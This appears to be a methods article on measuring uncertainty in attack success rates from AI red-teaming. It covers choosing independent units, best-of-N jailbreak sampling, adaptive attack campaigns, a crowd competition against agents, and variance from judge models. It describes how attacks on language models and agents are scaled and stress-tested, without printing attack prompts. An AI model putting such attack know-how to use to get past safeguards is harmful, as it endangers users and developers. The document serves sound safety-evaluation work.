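| 50% on 16 cases, 0% on 24 | 20% | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% on 10 cases, 0% on 30 | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the middle row, ten attempts break nearly all of the 16 weak cases and none of the others. The buyer has about 16 successes in 40 results, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 55%. Her margin is nearly twice the 8 points she had for the rate per transcript from the same data. If she cut each case's 25 runs into five blocks of five and counted 200 results, she would be pooling again. The engineer has almost no uncertainty here, because a case that breaks half the time nearly always breaks within ten attempts.

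### Rates with different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs support a conclusion about safety or attack strength only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Many published comparisons fail the first condition because the two rates count attempts differently.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The study generated one response per request for the rival, but for its own method it sampled eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show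 which method is better, and confidence intervals wouldn't help. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

They then tested how much extra attempts matter by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because some requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two settings can have the same average θ but very different success rates within k attempts, as in the table above.

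A fair comparison also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study, which gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts on the same requests, reported 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical and some of the requests were harmless. But with requests as the units, the margin of error on the 83% is about 6 points, so there is little evidence that the best jailbreak beat plain repetition.

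Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack variant works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best variant. If one variant works on half the requests and a second works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. An evaluator who picks the best variant also needs to measure it on new requests, since its lead on the original ones is probably partly due to luck.

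The choice of k can also affect whether an evaluation finds a difference between two agents. Milletarì and Kundu compared an agent before and after extra training on business tasks. On a single attempt, the trained version's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher. Within five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and within 20 the success rates were almost the same.

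### From 100 attempts to 1,000

The estimator works only if the evaluator has at least k runs per case, and a determined attacker may make thousands of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for predicting the rate at large k from fewer runs. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit both parameters to the number of successes on each request. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), so the rate within N attempts follows from the rate within a smaller number n:

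ASR within N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR within n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack breaks 70% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The unbroken share falls from 30% to 30% × 0.1^0.4, or 12%, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 88%. A smaller α means that more requests have a θ close to zero, and the unbroken share then falls more slowly. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but the formula implies this.)

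Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simple alternative, which treats each request's observed rate as its true θ, was off by 12.0 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never break, but a request with a θ of 0.002 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one within 1,000.

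SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The worst underestimate was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, so a safety team shouldn't treat a prediction as an upper limit. Extrapolation matters because the ranking of attack methods can change as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th. Within 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other.

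Requests are still the units for a claim about new requests. The variance of the estimated α is inversely proportional to the number of requests, and cutting them from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Feng and colleagues' interval for the formula above accounts for uncertainty in α but treats the starting rate as known. A starting rate of 70% measured on 159 requests has a margin of about 7 points for new requests. That alone adds about 3 points to the margin at 1,000 attempts, so the buyer would need a wider interval than theirs.

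The beta model also assumes that every request will eventually succeed. If half the cases have a θ of 0 and half have 0.2, the true rate levels off at 50%, but SABER fitted to 100 attempts per case would predict roughly 70% within 1,000 attempts. Most predictions in the 12 tests were too low, so this wasn't the main problem there, but it could be for an agent that can't carry out some of the malicious tasks at all, for example because it has no tool for sending money.

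### Successes that don't repeat

A search that stops at the first success tends to select lucky results. The model may have given an unusually compliant reply, or the judge may have made a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will mark 63% of unbroken cases as broken within 100 attempts.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured this instability with four automated attacks, five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and two judge models. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned "harmful" k times in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so the judge's randomness caused it. For one attack, the ASR at k = 10 was 86% with a judge temperature of 0 and 32% with a judge temperature of 1.

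The rule for accepting attack texts during the search also affected success rates. Some texts had to pass ten verdicts, while others had to pass only one. When Monteuuis and colleagues later required ten verdicts again, texts from the stricter search had success rates 12 to 30 points higher.

They conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but the drop doesn't establish that. If a judge flags a borderline reply 90% of the time, it will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Requiring ten verdicts in a row is the opposite of accepting one success in ten, and it suits a claim about reliability better than a claim about an attacker who needs to succeed once.

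Evaluators should retest an attack in fresh runs before reporting how often it works, because counting the run that led the search to select it biases the estimate upward. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks from their competition, and many failed even on the model they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Monteuuis and colleagues also count each pair of a prompt and an attack seed as an independent result. They report 1,000 prompts and five seeds in their appendix, or 5,000 pairs, but mention a set of only ten prompts in their results section, which would make 50 pairs. For an ASR of 80%, the Wilson interval is about 79% to 81% with 5,000 results and 67% to 89% with 50. For a claim about new prompts, the cautious choice is to count each of the ten prompts as one result, which widens the interval to 49% to 94%.

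### Is a campaign of a hundred probes one trial?

The formulas so far assume that every attempt on a case has the same chance of success. That isn't true of an adaptive campaign, in which the attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. The outcome of one attempt then affects the outcome of the next, even if the target model keeps no memory between conversations.

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, argues in a preprint that the whole campaign is the independent unit. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, "has run one trial, not a hundred". To replicate the campaign, an evaluator has to use a different operator or seed and carry nothing over from the first attempt. If two of ten such campaigns succeed, each with 100 probes, the evaluator has two successes in ten trials, and the exact confidence interval for the success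 rate is about 3% to 56%.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives an invented example in which a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of nine towards the model being safe. If the unsafe model's harm rate on a fixed benchmark were 0.1% and the safe model's 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much. But if the campaign would succeed 85% of the time against the safe model, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators therefore need to try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe and estimate how often it would succeed against an acceptable one.

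Kaur is right to count the campaign as one trial for claims such as "a new expert would probably fail to break this agent", because one expert's hundred failures may all come from the same blind spot. For other claims, counting it as one trial discards information.

An evaluator can run the attack text from one campaign 50 times in fresh conversations. This gives her 50 independent results for a claim about that text on that case. She can also record how many probes each campaign needed to succeed. With ten campaigns, she could plot the share that had not yet succeeded after each probe, much as doctors plot the share of patients still alive after each month. Campaigns are still the units, but the curve gives her far more information than "two of ten succeeded".

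Failed probes can support a limited statistical claim even if they aren't independent. Suppose every probe had at least a 3% chance of success, given everything the attacker had learned by then. The chance of 100 failures in a row would be at most 0.97^100, or about 4.8%, however the attacker adapted. After 100 failures, the evaluator can therefore reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that this attacker had at least a 3% chance on every probe. She can't conclude that the attacker's best probe had a low chance of success, or that another attacker would have failed.

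Kaur's rule also doesn't apply to a program that sends 100 prewritten probes in separate conversations, because no result changes what comes next. For partly adaptive campaigns, the design effect gives a rough guide. If two probes from the same campaign have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 probes give about as much information about the average success rate per probe as nine independent ones. But the evaluator can't estimate this correlation from one campaign, so until she has run several, she can safely count each campaign only as one unit.

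The requirement to carry nothing over is easier to meet with software than with people. An evaluator can restart an automated attacker with a new seed, and the result supports a claim about that program, as with optimiser seeds. A human tester who starts again still remembers what worked earlier. If one person attacks all 40 cases in turn, the campaigns all depend on that person's skill, and later ones also draw on what the person learned in earlier ones.

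### Human attackers as clusters

Suppose ten red-teamers make 100 attempts each and succeed 200 times in total. Two experts succeed in 70% of their attempts, and the other eight succeed in 7.5%. The pooled interval is again 17.5% to 22.5%. If the evaluator wants to know how well other red-teamers like these would do, she has ten units, and a t interval over their ten success rates runs from about 1% to 39%. If she is worried only about experts, the 20% average is the wrong figure and she has two units. If the ten work in two teams whose members share discoveries with each other, the teams are the units.

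Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers, offering $40,000 in prizes. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, the data contained 271,588 attempts by 464 participants. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published success rates are per attempt, so unsubmitted attempts count as failures.

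| Type of agent | Cases | ASR per attempt | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

Judging by their width, the other two intervals also treat every attempt as independent, so like the tool-use interval discussed earlier, they are too narrow for a claim about new attackers or new cases. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and that participants could choose which models and cases to attack. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

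Unequal effort reduces the effective number of people further. Suppose 20 of the 464 participants had made half of all attempts and the other 444 had made the other half, with attempts divided equally within each group. If differences between people were the main source of error, the overall ASR would be about as precise as if it came from 77 equally active participants.

Some successful attacks also closely resembled each other. In a curated set of 2,679 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 near-identical ones that worked across 21 cases and nine models, all from one participant. The software that removed exact duplicates kept them because their wording differed slightly, but all 63 probably came from a single discovery. Another group of 19 similar attacks came from nine participants, who may have copied one another or known the same published trick, so even participants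 may not be fully independent.

An alternative is to treat the whole crowd as one attacker and count the cases it broke. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 0.5% success rate per attempt has a pooled margin of about 0.1 percentage points because there were about 12,000 attempts. The crowd broke 13 of 37 cases, with an average of more than 300 attempts per case, which gives a rate of 35% and a Wilson interval of 22% to 51%. This rate estimates the share of similar cases that this crowd would break with similar effort, provided that the cases are otherwise independent. They may not be, because one discovery can break many cases at once, as the participant with the 63 attacks shows.

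The competition is the independent unit for a claim about what a new crowd of attackers would achieve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeated rounds could show how much results vary between crowds, but only if the rounds share some models and cases. Otherwise, a change in the ASR might reflect a harder test. Organisers would also need to separate newcomers from returning participants, who bring the templates that worked last time.

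## Shared cases, shared judges and comparisons between models

Runs nest neatly inside cases, and cases inside families. That stops being enough when an evaluator tests several models, because she usually gives all of them the same cases. Statisticians call such data crossed. Each result then belongs to two clusters, its case and its model, and neither contains the other. This table shows which results share a cause with Model B's result on case 2:

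| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | – | same model | – |
| Case 2 | same case | this result | same case |
| Case 3 | – | same model | – |
| Case 4 | – | same model | – |

*Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) gives an example from schools. If results cluster only by student, two students' results are independent. If they also cluster by teacher, two students who share a teacher may have dependent results. Clark's participants and words were crossed in the same way. If the evaluator also tries every attack on every case and uses one judge throughout, each result belongs to four clusters, and the same judge scores every cell in the table.

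### Two models on the same cases

Sharing cases makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the buyer is choosing between the agent in the running example, which has an ASR of 20%, and a rival with an ASR of 30%. Both ran 25 times on each of the same 40 cases. For each agent, the 40 success rates have a standard deviation of 0.26, so each ASR has a standard error of 4.1 points. If she treats the two ASRs as independent, their difference has a standard error of √(4.1² + 4.1²), or 5.8 points. Her interval for the 10-point gap runs from −1.4 to 21.4 points, which includes zero.

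But the two ASRs aren't independent. If the 40 cases happen to be unusually easy to attack, both ASRs will be too high, and much of that error will cancel when she subtracts one from the other. Miller gives the variance of the difference as

Var(A − B) = [Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)] / K

where s_A and s_B are the two agents' scores on a case and K is the number of cases. She doesn't need to work out the covariance. She can subtract the scores case by case and divide the standard deviation of the 40 differences by √40.

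If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.068 = 0.034, and the variance of the difference is (0.068 + 0.068 − 0.068)/40 = 0.0017. The standard error falls to 4.1 points and the interval becomes 1.9 to 18.1 points. This interval excludes zero, so we can now conclude from the same transcripts that the rival is easier to attack.

Pairing halves the variance here, as it always does when the correlation is 0.5 and the two variances are equal. In a similar example, Miller reports that the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12. The error carries over to his sample-size example, where he calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions instead of about 730.

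Pairing removes only the variation from which cases the evaluator drew, not the noise in individual runs. With one run per case, the correlation between the agents' results would be about 0.2, and pairing would cut the variance by a little under a fifth. Pairing by case makes no difference for the engineer, whose cases never change. His margin depends only on the run noise and is about 3 points.

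Once the case is fixed, run 7 of one agent has no more in common with run 7 of the other than with run 12, so there is no reason to pair runs by number. If the buyer treated the 1,000 pairs of runs as independent, her margin would wrongly shrink from 8.1 points to 3.4. Matching sampling seeds doesn't help either, because two different models will turn the same random numbers into unrelated text. Pairing results by environment seed does make sense if the seed determines which emails fill the inbox, because two agents with the same seed then faced the same inbox.

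When an evaluation compares more than two models, each additional comparison is another chance to find a false difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three did after correcting for the 15 comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

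### One judge behind every verdict

All 1,000 verdicts in the running example come from one judge. If that judge is too quick to see a success, it will probably raise the ASR on many cases at once, and more transcripts won't average this out. An evaluator can allow for it by treating her judge as one of several she might reasonably have used. With J judges who each mark every transcript, the variance of the ASR gains another term:

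judge variance / J

If the ASRs from such judges have a standard deviation of 4 points, the buyer's margin rises from 8.1 to 11.3 points with one judge and to 9.3 points with three. With one judge and unlimited cases, it would still be 7.8 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated this kind of error on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judge models marked 141 responses as safe or unsafe, with up to five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rate. A further 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from the wording affecting judges differently.

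Messing then projected the standard error for other designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with all five wordings and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduce the error by only another 5%. Repeats add little because they average out only the noise within each judge, which is already small.

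These projections are a good reason to use several judges, but the percentages are uncertain. With only three judges, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between them would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The 141 responses aren't independent either, because they are four models' answers to the same 36 prompts, minus three refusals. For a claim about new prompts there are 36 units, so Messing's analysis may understate how much the choice of prompts matters. (Messing works under contract for MLCommons, and the published benchmark doesn't rely on a single general-purpose judge.)

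Messing also tested how sample size affects coverage, using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The target was the average verdict across three judges and five wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around that one judge's verdict.

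### Replacing the judge

One good judge can be at least as good as several. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) tested Garak, an open-source program that sends known attacks to a model and reports ASRs. The study re-scored the same responses from three models, using the language model Grok-4.1 in place of Garak's default evaluators, which mostly look for set phrases. Grok-4.1 and the default evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In a category that tests whether models go along with false claims, they disagreed on 97% of responses.

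To estimate whether Grok or the default evaluators were right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the responses in the 22 categories. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and the default evaluators 72%, though the default evaluators did better in four categories. A majority vote among Grok and two weaker judges agreed 88% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone. GPT-5.2 matched one human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, so small differences between judges are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

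Erez and colleagues conclude that ASRs can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. This figure is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary margin of error. They set the half-width of each interval to the share of responses on which Grok and the reference model disagreed, but the ASR shifts by that much only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. If each judge flags ten responses that the other passes, they disagree on 20 responses but produce the same ASR.

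A bias that all the judges share will survive any vote among them. To remove it, the evaluator needs labels from people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form estimates the ASR as

judge's ASR on all transcripts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on a labelled sample

Suppose a person labels one random transcript from each of the 40 cases. She rejects four that the judge counted as successes and finds one success that it missed. The correction is −3/40, or −7.5 points, which lowers the ASR to 12.5%. But the correction alone has a margin of about 11 points, so 40 labels are too few for a precise result. Arawjo also found that high agreement between a judge and people doesn't make it safe to skip the correction. In simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced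 too many false positives, and for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

When one judge scores two models, any harshness that affects both equally cancels in the difference between their scores, much as case difficulty does. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on reducing judge bias, relies on this to estimate how much a model's responses vary, since the same judges score every response. The bias doesn't cancel if the judge is harsher on one model than the other. For example, a judge that looks for refusal phrases penalises whichever model more often deflects a request without refusing outright.

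*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this interaction in 350,000 judgments of answers to general questions. Its variance shrinks only as judges are added, however many questions each one marks. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Anand estimated that if one judge drawn from six current models marked unlimited questions, 80% of the variance in scores would reflect real differences between systems. The estimate fell to 60% when three more models, including a weak one and an old one, were added to the pool of possible judges.

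Judges that chose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, showed almost no such interaction. But these judges picked a system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand also found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. An evaluator who uses three models from one developer therefore has fewer than three independent judges. These were not safety tests, so the effects may be larger or smaller in attack evaluations.

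### Five models are five units

Suppose an evaluator tests five models on the 40 cases, 25 times each, and gets ASRs of 8%, 12%, 20%, 25% and 35%, which average 20%. If she wants to estimate how vulnerable models of this kind are in general, her 5,000 transcripts give her only five units, one per model. The five ASRs have a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so the standard error is 10.7/√5 = 4.8 points. With the t multiplier of 2.78 for five results, the interval is about 7% to 33%. Pooling the transcripts would give an interval of 18.9% to 21.1%.

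Even the wider interval assumes that the five models resemble a random sample. If three of them are versions of the same model, the evaluator has closer to three independent units than five.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work. It examined whether a single safety score would rank the models consistently if the scaffold or benchmark changed. The estimated consistency was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1, but resampling the five models gave an interval from 0 to 0.88. Five models were therefore too few to tell whether the score was useless or fairly good. About 59% of the variance came from different models doing well on different benchmarks, which made consistent ranking difficult.

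### Two-way clustering

The interval of 7% to 33% still omits the error from the choice of cases. All five models faced the same 40 cases, so the spread between models, like the spread between sweeps, can't show whether those cases were unusually easy. For a claim about new models *and* new cases, the interval has to include the error from sampling both.

Two-way clustering does this by adding up the covariances between all results that share a model or a case:

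Var = Var clustered by model + Var clustered by case − Var clustered by model-and-case pair

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both count pairs of runs of the same model on the same case. In the example, the variance by model is 4.8², or about 23 in squared percentage points. If each case's average over the five models has a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance by case is 20²/40 = 10. If the 200 success rates, one per model and case, have a standard deviation of 28 points, the overlap is 28²/200 = 3.9. The total variance is therefore 23 + 10 − 3.9, or about 29, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points and an interval of 5% to 35%.

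*On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* (2023) traces the method to two 2011 papers by economists and finds that the usual normal approximation holds under mild conditions. That result applies when there are many clusters, and five models are too few. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters and report that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. The t multiplier above is a rough correction for having so few clusters.

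The evaluator can also compute the interval by resampling. The pigeonhole bootstrap draws models and cases separately, with replacement, and uses the results for each pairing of a drawn model with a drawn case. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that this method is valid in large samples. For small samples, *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops tests that don't require many clusters.

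According to *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), two-way clustering of crossed data is justified only if the researcher sampled clusters or assigned treatments along both dimensions. A buyer choosing between two named agents isn't sampling agents, so she needs only the differences between their results on each case.

### Random effects and the red-teaming instructions study

A crossed random-effects model also handles shared causes, but it describes them explicitly. For yes/no results, a typical version is

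log-odds of success = overall level + case effect + model effect + effect of this case on this model

A random-effects analysis treats each effect as a random draw and estimates its variance. This suits an evaluator who has missing cells, wants to know where the variation comes from or needs to adjust for other factors, but she has to specify the right effects and assume a distribution for them. Two-way clustering needs fewer assumptions and is simpler for an average or a regression coefficient when there are dozens of clusters in each dimension. If her claim covers only the AI models she tested, she should give each one its own fixed effect.

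Leaving out a random effect can make a standard error too large or too small. Mandujano Reyes first fitted the exam data with a random effect for subject area but none for question. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, which was too large because the fit did not account for both models answering the same questions. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the paired result.

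Omitting an effect from the analysis can also make results look too certain. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the instructions given to red-teamers change how many attacks succeed. A language model rewrote each of five real instruction templates for three kinds of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. An automated attacker then turned each of the 45 resulting instructions into 100 attacks on each of five models. One judge marked all 20,812 valid attack-response pairs.

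Feffer and colleagues fitted a model with random effects for the kind of harm, the template and the target model. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). Attacks also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones, and more often with the least detailed descriptions of harm than with more detailed ones. All four effects were statistically significant.

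The main comparison is between instructions of different lengths, so it has at most 45 independent units, not 20,812. Each instruction produced about 460 results, but the statistical model has no random effect for instruction, so it treats these results as independent evidence about length after adjusting for template, harm and target. If results from the same instruction had a remaining correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be 5.6. The advantage of short over medium-length instructions would still be significant, but the advantage of long over medium-length ones would not.

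The other properties have even fewer units. Examples and definitions come from the template, so each has only five units, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between templates could explain these results. The averages suggest that two of the five templates contain examples. Even if both had outperformed the other three, this would happen by chance one time in ten.

The study tests the level of detail on three kinds of harm, with one description of each harm per level. Moving from low to medium detail lowered the ASR by 0.3 points for autonomy, 1.5 for physical harm and 4.7 for psychological harm. With the kind of harm as the unit, the average drop is 2.2 ± 5.6 points, so the results don't establish that the pattern holds for other harms. The random effect for harm doesn't solve this, because it shifts all three levels of detail together and cancels when we compare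 them. We would have to add another term to the model to let the effect of detail differ between harms.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the study with a stronger attacker and found the same patterns, so the patterns are less likely to depend on one attacker. The repeat used the same templates and harms, so it adds no independent units for claims about either.

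## Computing and reporting an interval once the unit is chosen

The buyer treats the 40 cases as her units, so she needs to use 40 groups of 25 transcripts to compute an interval for all such cases. She can average within each case, compute a clustered standard error, resample whole cases, or fit a statistical model of cases and runs. These methods give nearly the same interval on her data, but they can differ a lot when an evaluation has few units or few successes.

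### Averaging within each unit

The simplest method reduces each case to one number and then treats the 40 numbers as an ordinary sample:

1. Compute the share of successful runs for each case.
2. Average the 40 shares to get the ASR.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the 40 shares by √40 to get the standard error.
4. Multiply the standard error by the t multiplier for 39 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of units), which is 2.02.

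With an ICC of 0.4, the standard error is 4.1 points, as before, so the margin is 8.3 points and the interval runs from 11.7% to 28.3%.

This method assumes that the cases are independent and that an average of 40 shares is roughly normally distributed. It needs no assumption about the runs within a case. They can influence one another, because the spread between the shares already reflects any such influence.

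Every case gets equal weight, which matters if some cases have more runs than others. Suppose an evaluator has 40 cases. She runs 30 of them 25 times each and finds an ASR of 10%. She runs the other ten, which are the weakest, 100 times each and finds an ASR of 50%. The overall ASR is 20% if every case counts equally and 33% if every transcript does. For a claim about cases, 33% is too high, because she ran the weakest ones more often.

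### The clustered standard error

Miller gives a formula that works directly on the table of transcripts. It starts with the naive standard error and adds a correction for agreement within cases:

SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of transcripts, s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the ASR. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs of the same case.

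In the example, the naive SE² is 0.16/1,000, or 0.00016. With an ASR of 20%, a pair of successes adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the sum, a pair of failures adds 0.04, and a pair with one of each subtracts 0.16. These amounts would cancel on average if runs of the same case agreed no more often than chance, but here the 24,000 ordered pairs add an average of about 0.062 each. The correction is therefore 24,000 × 0.062/1,000,000, or 0.0015. The total is 0.00166, which gives a standard error of 4.07 points and, with the usual multiplier of 1.96, a margin of 8.0 points.

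*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) lists conditions under which this kind of standard error works in large samples. The clusters must be independent, and none may be so large that it dominates the data. Every result must have the same expected value, whatever the size of its cluster. The evaluator who gave her weakest cases extra runs violated this last condition.

Hong and colleagues' method also covers measures that aren't simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses in one number. They also use it to test for non-inferiority, which means that a new model is not worse than an old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Such a test suits a developer who wants to show that an update hasn't made an agent easier to attack. A non-significant difference between the two versions wouldn't show that, because the test may just have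 had too few cases.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the data. In the cluster version, the evaluator draws whole cases:

1. Draw 40 cases at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 25 runs of every drawn case.
3. Compute the ASR of this new set.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times.
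5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 ASRs as the ends of the interval.

The resulting interval is about 12% to 28%. The evaluator has to assume the cases are independent and the 40 are varied enough to represent the population. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, but it is useful for quantities with no convenient formula, such as the share of cases that break within ten attempts.

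*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that makes the method easy to apply, with a function that resamples whole clusters. Chandrahas checked the coverage of the library's bootstrap intervals in 200 simulated trials, which are enough to catch a serious bug but too few to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 92%.

An evaluator can also redraw at two levels, first the cases and then the runs within each drawn case. For the buyer's question, redrawing the runs counts their noise twice, because the spread between cases already includes it. This makes the interval about 3% too wide with 25 runs per case and about 10% too wide with two. For the engineer's question, the evaluator should keep all 40 cases and redraw only the runs within each.

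Real data can have more levels. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the system completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human professional. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The tasks belong to 79 families, and the systems attempted tasks repeatedly, so the levels are families, tasks and runs.

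Nguyen and Fithian use the family as the unit when they compare statistical models of these data, which gives them 79 units instead of 228. They also keep each family together when they split the data for fitting and testing. Otherwise a statistical model could predict a task well just because it was fitted to a similar task from the same family. To get an interval for a time horizon on new kinds of task, an analyst could repeatedly resample the 79 families, each time refitting the curve of success against task length and reading off the horizon.

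METR reduces the influence of large families by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single tasks. This changes which average the analysis estimates, but the interval calculation still has to account for the correlation between results within a family.

Resampling also can't correct a badly chosen curve. METR's standard analysis assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend, they found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Some of their new time-horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Even with the right units, those intervals could have missed this error, because METR would have fitted the same kind of curve to every resample.

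### A model of the levels

Instead of working only with averages, an evaluator can model how cases differ and how runs vary within a case. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe a beta-binomial model for benchmarks made up of several tasks. Applied to attack cases, it has two parts:

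θ for each case ~ Beta(α, β)

successes in m runs of that case ~ Binomial(m, θ)

The average success rate is α/(α + β) and the ICC is 1/(α + β + 1). For example, an ASR of 20% and an ICC of 0.4 correspond to α = 0.3 and β = 1.2. The evaluator finds the values of α and β that make her 40 success counts most likely, and bases the interval on the range of values that fit almost as well. In a Bayesian analysis, she also chooses a prior, a distribution describing what she considers plausible before seeing the data. The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the model and the prior are right.

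The evaluator can instead use the random-effects model described earlier, also called a mixed model, with overall log-odds μ and a normally distributed effect for each case. To get the ASR, she has to average the success rates over the whole distribution of case effects. Converting μ alone into a percentage gives the success rate on a typical case, not the ASR. If μ is −3 and the case effects have a standard deviation of 3, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time on a typical case, but the average over all cases is about 19% because the attack works very well on a minority of them.

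In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) uses a Bayesian version of this model in AISI's software for ending an evaluation early, and prefers it to the beta-binomial because its computation is more reliable. The model requires results within a group to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. An evaluator who runs the easy cases first and stops partway would break this condition, so Pilditch recommends presenting items in random order.

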